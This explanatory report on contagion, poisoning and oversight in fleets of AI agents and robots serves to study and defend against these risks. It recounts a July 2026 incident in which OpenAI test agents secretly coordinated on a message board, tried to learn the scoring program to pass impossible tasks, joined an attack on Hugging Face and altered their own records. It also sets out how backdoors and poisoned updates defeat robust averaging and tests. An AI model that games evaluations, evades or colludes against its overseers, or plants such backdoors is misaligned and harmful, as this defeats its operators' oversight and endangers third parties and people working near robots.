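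Every agent faced each task in three versions. The normal version gave it a legitimate request, and the direct version gave it a malicious one. For the inherited version, a Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals first worked on the malicious request until it was about to take the harmful action. The researchers then gave this unfinished work to the tested agent as if it were the agent's own history, with the instruction "Continue".

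| Model | Harmful action, normal task (%) | Harmful action, direct request (%) | Harmful action, inherited work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

The agents almost never caused harm on their own but often continued harm that another agent had begun. GLM-5.3, for example, refused or failed to carry out most direct requests, yet completed more than half of the same harmful actions when they were already in progress. A test that only checks whether an agent obeys malicious requests would underestimate how easily it picks up bad behaviour from another agent.

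Each percentage comes from 20 tasks, each attempted once, so the figures are rough. The increase from direct requests to inherited work is fairly clear for DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, but could be chance for the other two. A result of 0 out of 20 on normal tasks could still mean a true rate of up to about 14%.

The researchers also cut the inherited work short at different points. GLM-5.3 Flash then caused harm in 6 of 60 trials, all of them among the 22 where the inherited work included a complete command for some action. If this holds more widely, a ready-made command may influence the next agent more than pages of reasoning do, and skill libraries store many such commands.

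Recovery is central to the theory, but the experiment did not measure it. An agent that caused no harm might have recognised the problem or run out of time. DeepSeek caused no harm in any of its 60 trials with shortened histories, but it never completed the safe alternative, and 22 of those trials timed out. GLM-5.3 Flash completed the safe alternative in 14 of its 60 trials.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading R from their results, because no agent in the experiment had the chance to pass the behaviour on. With a 40% adoption rate, the formula would give R = 1.2 for an agent that handed its work to three others, but the experiment did not measure that spread. The researchers also supplied the bad history themselves. In another test, they showed that two supposedly separate copies of a coding agent's software environment could exchange data over a shared network, but no model took part.

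Earlier experiments with memory contagion and destructive habits in distilled agents also tested only a single transfer. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, mentions a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that did examine misaligned behaviour passing between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce. Anderson adds that realistic spread may simply be hard to simulate.

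### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, a behaviour spread among hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. No one had planned to study how behaviour spreads. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into the way the task requires, so many agents had an impossible assignment. OpenAI says in a post on the incident that it meant most of its agents to stay isolated from one another, although it allowed some to delegate work.

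For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both organisations that study risks from AI. They found that agents looking for ways around their tasks had discovered they could leave messages for each other through a shared internal service. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' main aim was to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked, so that they could pass tests they couldn't solve.

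The investigators counted about 37,400 messages in which agents shared information or ideas, 19,300 in which they asked questions or made requests, 6,700 in which they reported results and 3,800 in which they coordinated work. Agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files. Together they reached some goals that a single agent probably could not have. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results might help the others.

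In several cases, behavior appears to have spread from one agent to another. After one agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board. According to Anderson, one agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that "peers doing it" was a reason to continue. Wijk and colleagues also traced the spread of a harmless habit, the use of personal mailboxes. Two agents appear to have invented them independently, and a later one looked at an existing mailbox and deliberately copied the idea.

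Other observations fit a common cause. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI describes in its incident report as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. Many copies had the same kind of impossible task and access to the same service, so they could have arrived at the same behaviour separately. The timing doesn't look like simple contagion either. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, but after six hours only 76 had. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched more batches of agents.

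The agents on the board were also a small, self-selected minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Anderson suggests that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already trying to cheat, which would have made it easier to influence. The 90% figure therefore cannot serve as an estimate of q for an ordinary agent. At least one agent judged another's actions malicious and decided not to take part, according to comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the investigation on the forum LessWrong.

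Wijk and colleagues don't know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether the group would otherwise have reached its goal. They also could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. One OpenAI researcher said that training agents to collaborate might explain why they followed each other's requests, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

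Nearly 10% of the agents' activity on the board was missing from the evidence, and some agents had altered parts of their own records. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, the same model that ran the remaining 5% or so of the agents involved. They found many mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

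The incident shows that agents can adopt and extend each other's unwanted behaviour on a large scale. It doesn't provide a value of R or much evidence about how fast a clumsy grip would spread among warehouse robots, which rarely search for ways around their instructions.

### When a repair outruns a fault

A fleet can share corrections through the same channels that spread mistakes. A thousand robots learning separately might each have to break a socket before learning to insert a plug gently, whereas a fleet can learn this from one update after the first few accidents. Sharing could therefore make robots safer overall.

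For a common-cause fault, the answer depends on how quickly people notice the problem and respond. Suppose engineers recognise a pattern after m accidents and need T days from then to repair every robot. If N robots each cause an average of a accidents a day, the expected total is roughly

m + N × a × T

Suppose a fault causes an accident once in 10,000 episodes and each robot completes 100 episodes a day, so each robot causes a = 0.01 accidents a day. A single robot would take almost three years to cause ten accidents, while a fleet of 1,000 would cause ten in a day. If engineers recognise the fault after ten accidents and need one more day to repair it, the fleet will cause about 20 in total. With 10,000 robots, they would recognise the fault within hours, but another 100 accidents would happen during the day of repair. A larger fleet therefore reveals a fault sooner, but causes more accidents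 in each hour that the repair takes.

When a fault spreads from agent to agent, a correction that spreads the same way has to spread faster, or it never catches up while both are growing. Suppose a fault starts in one agent and the number affected doubles every hour, while a correction also starts in one agent but doubles its reach every half hour. If the correction starts two hours after the fault, it catches up four hours after the fault began, when 16 agents are affected. If it starts five hours late, it catches up at ten hours, when the fault would have reached 1,024 agents. A server that can reach every agent at once has a large advantage, since at five hours it would have only 32 agents to correct.

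These calculations assume that robots adopt the correction as readily as the fault, which they may not. A forceful way of inserting plugs can spread because it is labeled successful more often than the gentle method that replaces it. Some robots will be offline when the correction arrives, and others may relearn the fault from old records. Operators also have a reason to release a correction gradually, because a hasty one that reaches every robot at once can become the next common-cause failure.

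The events at OpenAI show how a correction can arrive late or miss the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the shared service with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted experiments the next day, and by the evening of 8 July agents had set up new boards. Deleting the messages had not changed the models' tendency to look for such a channel. OpenAI traces the first boards to training runs in May and June.

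The agents' own corrections didn't help either, because they fixed mistakes in the attempt to cheat. When an agent's test set off a false alarm on the board, the agent posted a clarification so that the others would not waste their time. Anderson found no evidence that any agent tried to report the group or stop it.

Repairing every robot in a fleet doesn't undo the harm already done. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this. In their model, if nobody can intercept an irreversible action before it takes effect, no amount of monitoring or later correction can substitute for preventing it. The result follows almost directly from that assumption, which might not hold for a robot with a good force limiter. But many physical actions are over too quickly for a person to intervene. If a fleet has learned to hand over mugs of tea too fast, engineers can restore the old policy on every robot in a minute,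 but that won't heal the people already scalded.

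## Deliberate corruption of what robots share

*Poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of the data, updates or skills from which other robots learn, and it can create faults that tests miss. An accidental fault tends to appear about as often in tests as in use. If a robot drops a mug once in 1,000 episodes, a test of 3,000 episodes has a 95% chance of revealing the fault. But an attacker can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, such as a word in the instruction or an object in view. If the robot drops the mug only when a certain striped cup stands beside it, and the testers don't have such a cup, even 3 million episodes won't reveal the fault.

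An attacker who knows the checks can also design the fault to pass them. If the server discards unusually large updates, the attacker can send small ones. If a skill has to work before it enters a library, the attacker can hide the fault in one that works. Because the robots share a policy, whoever controls the trigger could make many of them fail at a chosen moment.

### Where a fault can enter

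| Entry point | What an attacker could change | Who receives the fault | Why a check might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot's recordings | Images, instructions or actions | Every robot whose policy learns from the pooled data | A few bad episodes are hard to find among thousands |
| One robot's model update | The parameters it returns after local training | Every robot that downloads the combined model | The server receives numbers without the recordings behind them |
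| A shared skill | Its instructions or code | Every agent that retrieves it | The skill may do its stated job in every test |
| The update server | The policy or the robot's other software | Every robot that installs the update | Robots normally trust what the server sends |

An attacker who controls the update server doesn't need to influence how the robots learn. Md Nur's *How one breached AI robot can disrupt an entire fleet* quotes Juraj Janosik of the cybersecurity company ESET, who worries more about stolen logins, management platforms and update systems than about attacks on individual robots. ESET sells security products, but his reasoning is sound because robots in a fleet often share one login service and one update channel.

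One such channel, the update files for four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, had a known weakness in early 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's register of software flaws, an outsider could alter the files and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree offered that February, but nobody had publicly documented a way to put an altered file on a robot without its owner's knowledge.

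A written skill can do its stated job and still contain a harmful instruction that takes effect only on rare occasions. ASPIRE's fresh agent, which tries to reproduce a skill's success, would have no reason to create such an occasion. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) cites a related test called MCPTox, which reported high attack success rates against real MCP servers, the programs that supply language-model agents with outside tools and data. The result suggests that agents will act on corrupted material from outside, but it doesn't show how many malicious skills public libraries contain. The paper also cites work in which poisoned content passed through a chain of models, each trained on text that another had produced.

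### Why the median is not enough

In federated averaging, every robot's numbers affect the result. Suppose ten robots each propose a change to one parameter. Nine send +1, and a hostile one sends −20. The mean is

(9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −1.1

so a single robot has reversed the direction of learning. The median, the middle value when the proposals are in order, is still +1. A *trimmed mean*, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives +1. Engineers call such rules *robust averaging*.

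These rules cope with −20 because it is so extreme. But honest robots also send differing values, so a hostile robot can send a false value that falls within their range. Suppose seven honest robots send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, with a median of 1.0. If three hostile robots all send 0.7, the median of all ten values drops to 0.85, although no single value looks suspicious. If the same shift of 0.15 happened every round and nothing corrected it, it would add up to 15 over 100 rounds.

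A real update changes many parameters at once, so it has a direction as well as a size. In federated reinforcement learning, agents improve a shared policy by trial and error and send their proposed changes to a server. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that turns the combined update as far as possible from the direction it would have had without the hostile agents. The attack maximises a quantity equal to 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two directions. This quantity is 0 when the directions agree and 2 when they are opposite.

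Fang and colleagues tested the attack on three small simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and keeping a pendulum upright. Nine of the 30 agents were hostile. One of the server's rules, FedPG-BR, was designed for this kind of learning and ignores updates whose size or direction differs too much from the median. It had withstood earlier attacks, but this one cut the reward on the cart task from 500 to 101.4. When the server used the ordinary median instead, the reward for landing the spacecraft fell from 219.3 to −33.3.

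In these tests, the attacker knew the server's rule and every agent's update, which would be hard to achieve in practice. An attacker who knew the rule but only the hostile agents' updates still cut FedPG-BR's reward on the cart task by about half, to 242.6.

### Voting between separate groups

As a defence, Fang and colleagues divide the agents into groups, and each group trains its own policy with a robust rule. Once trained, each policy proposes an action at every step, and the agent takes the one proposed most often. For continuous movements, it takes the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposals.

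With five groups, this *ensemble* restored FedPG-BR's reward on the cart task to 500. On the pendulum task, agents that acted at random during training had cut the reward with a trimmed mean to 152.7. The ensemble raised it to 1,000, the level that plain averaging reached without an attack. Each group still needed a robust rule, because the ensemble remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging.

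The mathematical guarantee covers far fewer hostile agents than the experiments did. For a vote between separate actions, it covers at most

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

hostile agents, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. If all five groups agree, the vote is safe against two hostile agents. If they split three to two, it isn't guaranteed against even one.

For continuous movements, the hostile agents must number fewer than half the groups, which again means two at most. Even then, the guarantee only limits how far they can shift the command:

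2w(K − h) / (K − 2h)

K is the number of groups, h is the number of hostile agents, and w is the largest distance between any group's proposal and the combined command before the attack. With five groups and w = 1 cm, one hostile agent could shift the command by up to 2.7 cm, and two could shift it by up to 6 cm.

The guarantee is this strict because it allows for one hostile agent ruining its whole group's policy. In the experiments, the robust rules inside the groups evidently prevented this, since the ensemble also held up on the cart task when 12 of the 30 agents were hostile. But those tests covered only a few known attacks. A guarantee against nine hostile agents would need at least 19 groups, with an average of fewer than two agents in each. Such small groups would lose much of the benefit of sharing, and each robot would have to run 19 policies at once.

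A limit on the number of hostile participants also gives little protection if one person can register many false robots. In *SoK*, a review with new experiments on image classifiers, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) compared backdoors planted by one hostile participant with the same backdoors planted by several. The extra participants raised the backdoors' success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting.

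### Honest robots in unusual places

The ten numbers in the first example could all be genuine. Suppose nine robots work on dry floors and learn to drive slightly faster, while the tenth works on an icy loading dock and learns to drive much more slowly. Taking the median, which is meant to protect the fleet, would discard the tenth robot's useful lesson, even though that robot may be the only one that has driven on ice.

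Fang and colleagues acknowledge that honest agents can resemble hostile ones, and count both towards the limit in their proof. With five groups, two honest robots in odd surroundings could be enough to reach that limit. In their experiment with differing surroundings, they added only a little random noise to the rewards, a much milder difference than the mismatched calibration Duan and colleagues found between honest sites.

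A server could keep such lessons by accepting a wider range of updates, but it would also let in more hostile updates. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off for federated learning in general by measuring how far a hostile update deviates from the honest ones. Outlier checks and robust averages stop large deviations. Small deviations get through, but the server can often remove their effects by briefly retraining the combined model on a small set of trusted data.

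If the outlier check catches deviations above 5 and retraining removes those below 3, an attacker who aims for 4 defeats both. Fenaux and colleagues adapted attacks to 13 existing defences, some of which already combined methods. They broke all 13 with at most four hostile participants out of 20, and sometimes with one. The attacker in these tests knew the defence and saw every honest update in advance.

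They choose the two parts of their own combinations to make this gap as small as possible. The best three combinations withstood every attack in the study, but they need clean examples that resemble the rest of the training data, typically numbering 1% to 4% of its size. In a robot fleet, those examples would presumably have to include some from the icy dock, or the retraining could weaken the legitimate lesson along with the malicious one.

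### Backdoors in robot models

Bühler and Schutera tested a backdoor on a physical SO-101 arm controlled by the small SmolVLA model. The arm had to put a Lego brick on a black square within 30 seconds. They trained the model on 320 normal episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. The poisoned episodes linked a made-up word in the instruction to one fixed pose, whatever the task.

| Poisoned episodes | Success without the trigger word (%) | Success with the trigger word (%) |
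|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50 | 27.8 |
| 1 | About 50 | 6.7 |
| 3 | About 50 | 0 |

After training on data with three poisoned episodes, less than 1% of the total, the arm failed all 90 trials with the trigger word, moving to the planted pose instead of reaching for the brick. In training, the word appeared only at the start of the instruction, but it also triggered the failure when placed in the middle or at the end.

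The unpoisoned model also did worse when the strange word appeared, so the result for a single poisoned episode should be compared with 27.8%, not 50%. Each model was tested without the word in only 30 trials, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. Still, someone who tested this arm with ordinary instructions would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

It is unknown how well the result would carry over to larger datasets. A collection shared by users of LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, contained about 22,900 episodes. Poisoning 1% of it would take about 230 episodes, and three episodes would be about 0.013%. Bühler and Schutera cite a study by Souly and colleagues in which 250 poisoned samples were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes. If an attack on robots also took a fixed number of poisoned episodes rather than a fixed share, adding clean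 data would give little protection.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, went beyond freezing an arm and tried to make a robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, using an object in view and a phrase in the instruction together as the trigger. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the planted sequence succeeded in an average of 75%, 52% and 48% of trials with three different models. Success rates for individual groups of tasks ranged from 10% to 100%.

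Li and colleagues also tested the backdoor on a physical Franka arm instructed to put a blue cup on a plate. When the trigger was present, the backdoor was meant to make the arm pick up a piece of fried chicken instead and put it in a rubbish bin or on the plate. The arm completed the planted sequence half the time.

Disrupting a task is easier than controlling it. *BadVLA* (2025) used everyday objects such as mugs as triggers, which sent simulated arms on detours and irregular paths. When Li and colleagues repeated that attack in simulation with physical objects as triggers, the three models failed their tasks at least 98% of the time on average.

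*FlowHijack* (2026) makes the trigger less conspicuous by using an ordinary state of the scene, such as an open drawer or an upside-down cup, in simulation and with a Franka arm. However, a tester might open the drawer by chance and set off the attack. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) optimises the appearance and position of a trigger object so that poisoning 1% of the demonstrations is enough, and reports sustained control of a robot's movements in physical trials.

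Even if a fleet operator checks every training recording and finds no corruption, the model it distributes could still contain a backdoor. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes how an attacker could add one by changing a limited number of bits in a finished model's stored parameters. In tests with two models on LIBERO, the trigger worked 90% to 100% of the time, while success at normal tasks fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

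Evidence from physical robots is growing but still limited. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had tested most earlier attacks only in simulation, and usually on a single model. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several backdoors tested only in simulation, including DropVLA, GoBA and SilentDrift. It also lists TrojanRobot, which its creators tested on a physical UR3e arm as well.

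The tests by Bühler and Schutera and by Li and colleagues also measured a model soon after poisoning. A fleet would keep training its policy on new, mostly unpoisoned episodes, which might weaken the backdoor. Among image classifiers, one attack reviewed by Lian and colleagues still worked between 57.8% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the dataset, after 120 rounds of training without poisoning. Twelve of the 19 studies in their review didn't measure whether the attack lasted.

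Testers can also look for the wrong trigger. Lian and colleagues found that when several hostile participants each planted one piece of a trigger, the most effective single piece typically worked 86% as often as the whole trigger. A defence that blocked only the complete trigger could therefore leave the pieces working.

### Flaws and attacks in commercial robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that several Unitree robots use for Wi-Fi setup. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw affected two four-legged and two humanoid models and could give an attacker within radio range complete control. According to the researchers, an infected robot could then find and take over other Unitree robots nearby without human help. The proof of concept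 they published only restarts a robot, so this spread was their assessment of what the flaw allowed, and they had not observed it in an attack.

Such an attack would be contagion even though no robot learned anything. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) notes that the affected models share firmware, the basic software built into a device. The attack would probably work on almost any of these robots that hadn't been patched, so the spread number R would depend mainly on how many unpatched robots came within range. A warehouse full of them would be at much greater risk than a home with one.

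Unitree was slow to make repairs. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025. In July it indicated that a fix might take years, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!). On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of its security problems, but a check on 7 October found that recent updates had not removed this one. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two more serious flaws in one of the humanoids, one of them reachable over Bluetooth. In late August 2026, owners still had no software version confirmed to repair either flaw.

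Researchers have also taken over robots in front of witnesses. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes a Unitree humanoid that stopped responding to its controller after about a minute. On command from a researcher at the security firm Darknavy, it then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. At a conference that month, Darknavy played a recording in which it controlled a Unitree G1 through the robot's radio link. According to heise online's *39C3*, Unitree said it could fix that vulnerability only in its next generation of hardware. The article mentions a network of thousands of hijacked robots only as a theoretical possibility.

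A widely shared video from 2024 appears to show a small robot called Erbai persuading 12 larger robots to leave a showroom in Shanghai. Md Nur reports that the episode was a planned test, so the video can give a misleading impression of how far such attacks have gone.

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, published in May 2026, collects many of the known flaws. It also reports that demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, indicated that a hijacked robot could pass an attack to others nearby, including robots not in active use. This is stronger evidence of spread than the proof published for the Bluetooth flaw, but it still comes from a demonstration. The report's account of 100 compromised humanoids in a weapons factory is fictional.

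Recorded Future considers a major incident involving such robots almost certain within the next decade. The company sells threat monitoring, so it has an interest in the warning, and its forecast implies that no incident on that scale had happened yet. In the much smaller real attack it gives as an example, a hacker remotely made Ecovacs robot vacuums broadcast obscenities and racial slurs. Recorded Future's brief account doesn't mention one vacuum infecting another or anyone corrupting what the vacuums had learned.

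## Checking, limiting and undoing what is shared

Suppose 1,000 robots pack phones into boxes using one shared policy. At one site nobody works beside the robots, and a robot there learned to close the lid without waiting for the space to clear. Operators labelled its quick episodes successes, and version 12 of the policy learned to copy them. Version 12 now closes the lid on someone's fingers about once in 10,000 episodes, but it looks like an improvement because it packs slightly more phones than version 11.

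### Testing before release

Engineers can first run version 12 on robots that supplied none of its training data. This shows whether its performance depends on the particular cameras and grippers of the robots it was trained on. The 96-robot study in *Learning from Fleet Experience* ran 120 such trials per task and measured task success. A safety test would also have to count unsafe events.

Suppose testers count them and see none in 120 trials. If the true rate is p per episode, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹²⁰. The highest rate they can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

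(1 − p)¹²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.025

The clean test therefore shows only that the injury rate is below about 2.5% per episode. Version 12's rate is 0.01%, so it has a 98.8% chance of passing. If each of the 1,000 robots then completes 100 episodes a day, the fleet will injure an average of ten people a day.

If n trials pass without an unsafe event, the upper limit on the rate of such events is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 episodes with no unsafe events, or about 47,000 if one occurs. A fleet as busy as AGIBOT's 96 robots would need about three days to run 30,000 episodes, and would have to start again for version 13 of the policy. Testing every version this way is impractical for a fleet that updates its policy every few minutes.

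Counting near misses makes each trial more informative. If one in 100 dangerous lid closings catches a finger, version 12 closes the lid dangerously in 1% of episodes, and 120 trials have a 70% chance of including at least one dangerous closing. But the testers have to know that lid timing matters, and the test must include a person, or at least a dummy hand, reaching into the box.

More trials on the same robots don't make up for testing too few robots. If one robot in ten has a worn gripper that the policy handles badly, there is an 81% chance that neither of two randomly chosen test robots has one. Testing new versions until one passes is also risky, because an unsafe version can pass by chance. If 20 candidate versions each have an unsafe rate of 2.5%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one completes 120 trials without an unsafe result. Engineers therefore need to run a fresh test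 on the version they choose. ASPIRE's check on new skills, which covers only the original task, has similar limits.

### Releasing to a few robots first

In a *staged release*, operators install an update on a small pilot group, compare it with the rest of the fleet, and add more robots only if they find no problem. For version 12, the numbers would be:

| Robots running version 12 | Expected injuries per day | Days for a 95% chance of at least one injury |
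|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 |

Staging reduces the injuries that follow the first one, but it doesn't prevent the first, which comes after 10,000 episodes on average, whatever the size of the group. If operators need a day to respond, a pilot group of ten robots causes another 0.1 injuries on average in that time, while the full fleet causes another ten. A short pilot will probably miss the fault, since ten robots have only a 26% chance of revealing it in three days.

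A fault with a rare trigger is even harder to find. Suppose a different update makes robots skid on icy loading docks, where 2% of the fleet works. A random pilot group of ten has an 82% chance of including none of those robots, and a pilot in July would miss the fault even if it included all of them. Operators can choose pilot robots from varied sites, but they need to know which differences matter. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can wait until every robot has the update before using the trigger.

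Pilot robots in a learning fleet also produce training data. If their recordings enter the common store, version 13 can learn the early lid closing while version 12 is still on trial, and spread it to robots outside the pilot. Operators therefore have to keep the pilot group's recordings and skills separate until the trial ends, which slows learning for the rest of the fleet.

### Limits that learning cannot change

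A separate controller can check every movement the policy outputs and slow or stop the robot if the speed, force or position exceeds a fixed limit. The controller doesn't use the learned policy, so its limits still hold when the policy has an unforeseen fault, such as a backdoor.

The safe speed depends on how close people are. If an arm moves at speed v, the controller takes t seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at a rate a, it stops after travelling

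vt + v²/(2a)

At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the arm travels 20 cm before it stops. At half the speed it travels 7.5 cm. The controller can therefore allow fast movements when nobody is near and slow the arm as someone approaches. Slowing the arm doesn't protect a worker whose fingers are already in the box, so the robot also needs a force limit that stops the lid when it meets resistance.

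Like the joint limits in EPFL's kinematic intelligence, these limits should be set for each receiving robot rather than shared with the skill, because a force that is safe with a padded gripper may not be safe with steel fingers. The controller also needs a separate, protected channel for updates. Otherwise, someone who takes over the update server can change both the policy and its limits.

A robot can still do harm within its limits, for example by slowly pouring hot tea over someone's hand. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a humanoid that cuts power to its legs will fall.

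### Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

People can recognise dangers that a force sensor can't measure, but a small team can't watch 1,000 robots. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was the first formal treatment of how to share a few supervisors among many learning robots. At each step, software scores how much each robot needs help and assigns the free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor either operates the robot remotely, which also produces training examples for the whole fleet, or resets it if it can't continue, for example because it has fallen over.

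They compare scoring rules by their *return on human effort*:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of supervisors and N is the number of robots. Each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in units of 100 steps. If ten supervisors spend 399 units helping 100 robots that complete 2,000 tasks, the return is (10 / 100) × 2,000 / (1 + 399) = 0.5.

Their new rule, C.U.R., gives priority to robots that can't continue, then to those whose policy is uncertain, then to those likely to fail soon. At first, though, it leaves stuck robots idle, because correcting working robots teaches the fleet more. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, C.U.R. completed more tasks than the alternatives when the robots had to walk on two legs, walk on four or turn a cube in a robotic hand. Its return was up to 8.8 times as high.

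Trained programs, not people, supervised the robots in those simulations. When two people supervised four physical arms pushing cubes, C.U.R. was only slightly ahead. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the policy can appear uncertain when it doesn't need help. They also assume in their model that supervisors understand every robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay.

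The return measures completed tasks but doesn't account for accidents. On the cube task, C.U.R. had the best return but also needed more resets, which means its robots dropped more cubes. A fleet that works near people would need a different measure.

### Calling for help before a failure

Sirius-Fleet, a system from the University of Texas at Austin, tries to call a person before something goes wrong. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that predicts how the scene in front of the robot will change. One program checks whether the prediction resembles moments just before people took over in the past. Another measures how far the prediction is from familiar situations. If either raises an alarm, a person watches the robot and decides whether to intervene. The corrections then help retrain both the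 policy and the alarms.

On ten tasks with a physical Franka arm, the policy's success rate without help rose from 25% to 71.5% over three rounds. With the alarms and human help, the rate reached 96.3%. In simulated kitchen tasks, the policy succeeded 40.3% of the time alone and 95.8% with help, so most of those successes depended on people. An operator who looked only at the success rate with help could overestimate how well the robots would work if they lost contact with their supervisors.

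The failure alarm learns from past interventions, so it might miss a dangerous way of closing a lid if no supervisor ever interrupted it. The other alarm becomes less sensitive as people intervene less. This is sensible if the policy is improving, but it could make things worse if the supervisors have just become used to the robot's recurring mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested the system with five operators and one type of arm, and say it works best for slow tasks in which a person has time to correct the robot.

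ARMADA lets several robots work at once and calls on a person only when its failure detector, FLOAT, raises an alarm. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) report that FLOAT was nearly 95% accurate on average across four physical tasks. They also report that the system increased the success rate more than fourfold and cut interventions by more than half compared with earlier methods that involve people.

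A failure detector that is 95% accurate would still raise many false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose it misses 5% of failures and raises an alarm in 5% of normal episodes. If the fleet runs 100,000 episodes a day and 1,000 fail, the detector would catch 950 failures and raise 4,950 false alarms. About five out of six alarms would be false, and at one minute per alarm, supervisors would need about 98 hours a day to respond. They may stop taking the alarms seriously.

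*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that looks for two particular kinds of failure. One detector checks for erratic changes in the robot's planned movements, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. Version 12 closes the lid smoothly and completes the task, so neither detector would be likely to flag it. Sentinel also detects failures only as they happen, which is too late to prevent trapped fingers.

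An AI model can also act as the supervisor, but taking over can cause new problems. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the model Astra supervised a robot policy from Xiaomi. In 11 cases, the policy succeeded alone but failed under supervision, and Astra intervened in all of them. In three of these, Astra's corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second attempt. In a check with another model, Sol, the system recovered only 11 of 35 failed attempts after it intervened.

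### Going back to an earlier version

Once operators trace the injuries to version 12, they can return every robot to version 11, which is called *rollback*. They first stop the server from sending version 12 to more robots, then install version 11 and check that each robot is running it. Robots that were offline must also switch to version 11 before they resume work.

Operators can undo an update only if the old version is available, still works with the robots' current hardware, and doesn't have the fault. Going back may also remove fixes that came with the new version. If version 12 contains the fault but also stopped robots from crushing batteries, operators have to choose between two known dangers or take the robots out of service until version 13 is ready.

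If nobody notices the fault until version 40, engineers first have to find out when it appeared. If they know that version 11 is safe, they can test a version halfway between 11 and 40, then keep halving the remaining range. This takes at most five tests, provided the fault persisted once it had appeared. Each test is short if they know what triggers the fault, such as a hand in the box, but may take 30,000 episodes if they don't.

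A rollback also has to cover stored episodes, memories and skills, or the robots may simply relearn the habit from them.

### Tracing a lesson to its source

To find the recordings that caused a fault, engineers need to know each one's *provenance*, or where it came from. A useful record for an episode would list the robot, its gripper, the site, the policy version and the person who supplied the label. A record for a policy version would list the earlier version it was developed from and the episodes used to train it. With these records, engineers could trace the quick lid closings to the site where nobody worked beside the robots.

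The same records can show which later versions learned from that site, but in a shared loop that soon includes all of them. The records show which versions a bad episode could have affected, but not how strongly. They can also be false. A digital signature shows that an episode was signed with a certain robot's secret key, but an attacker who has stolen the key can make fabricated episodes look genuine. Detailed provenance records from people's homes would also create a privacy problem.

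### Why deleting the source may not be enough

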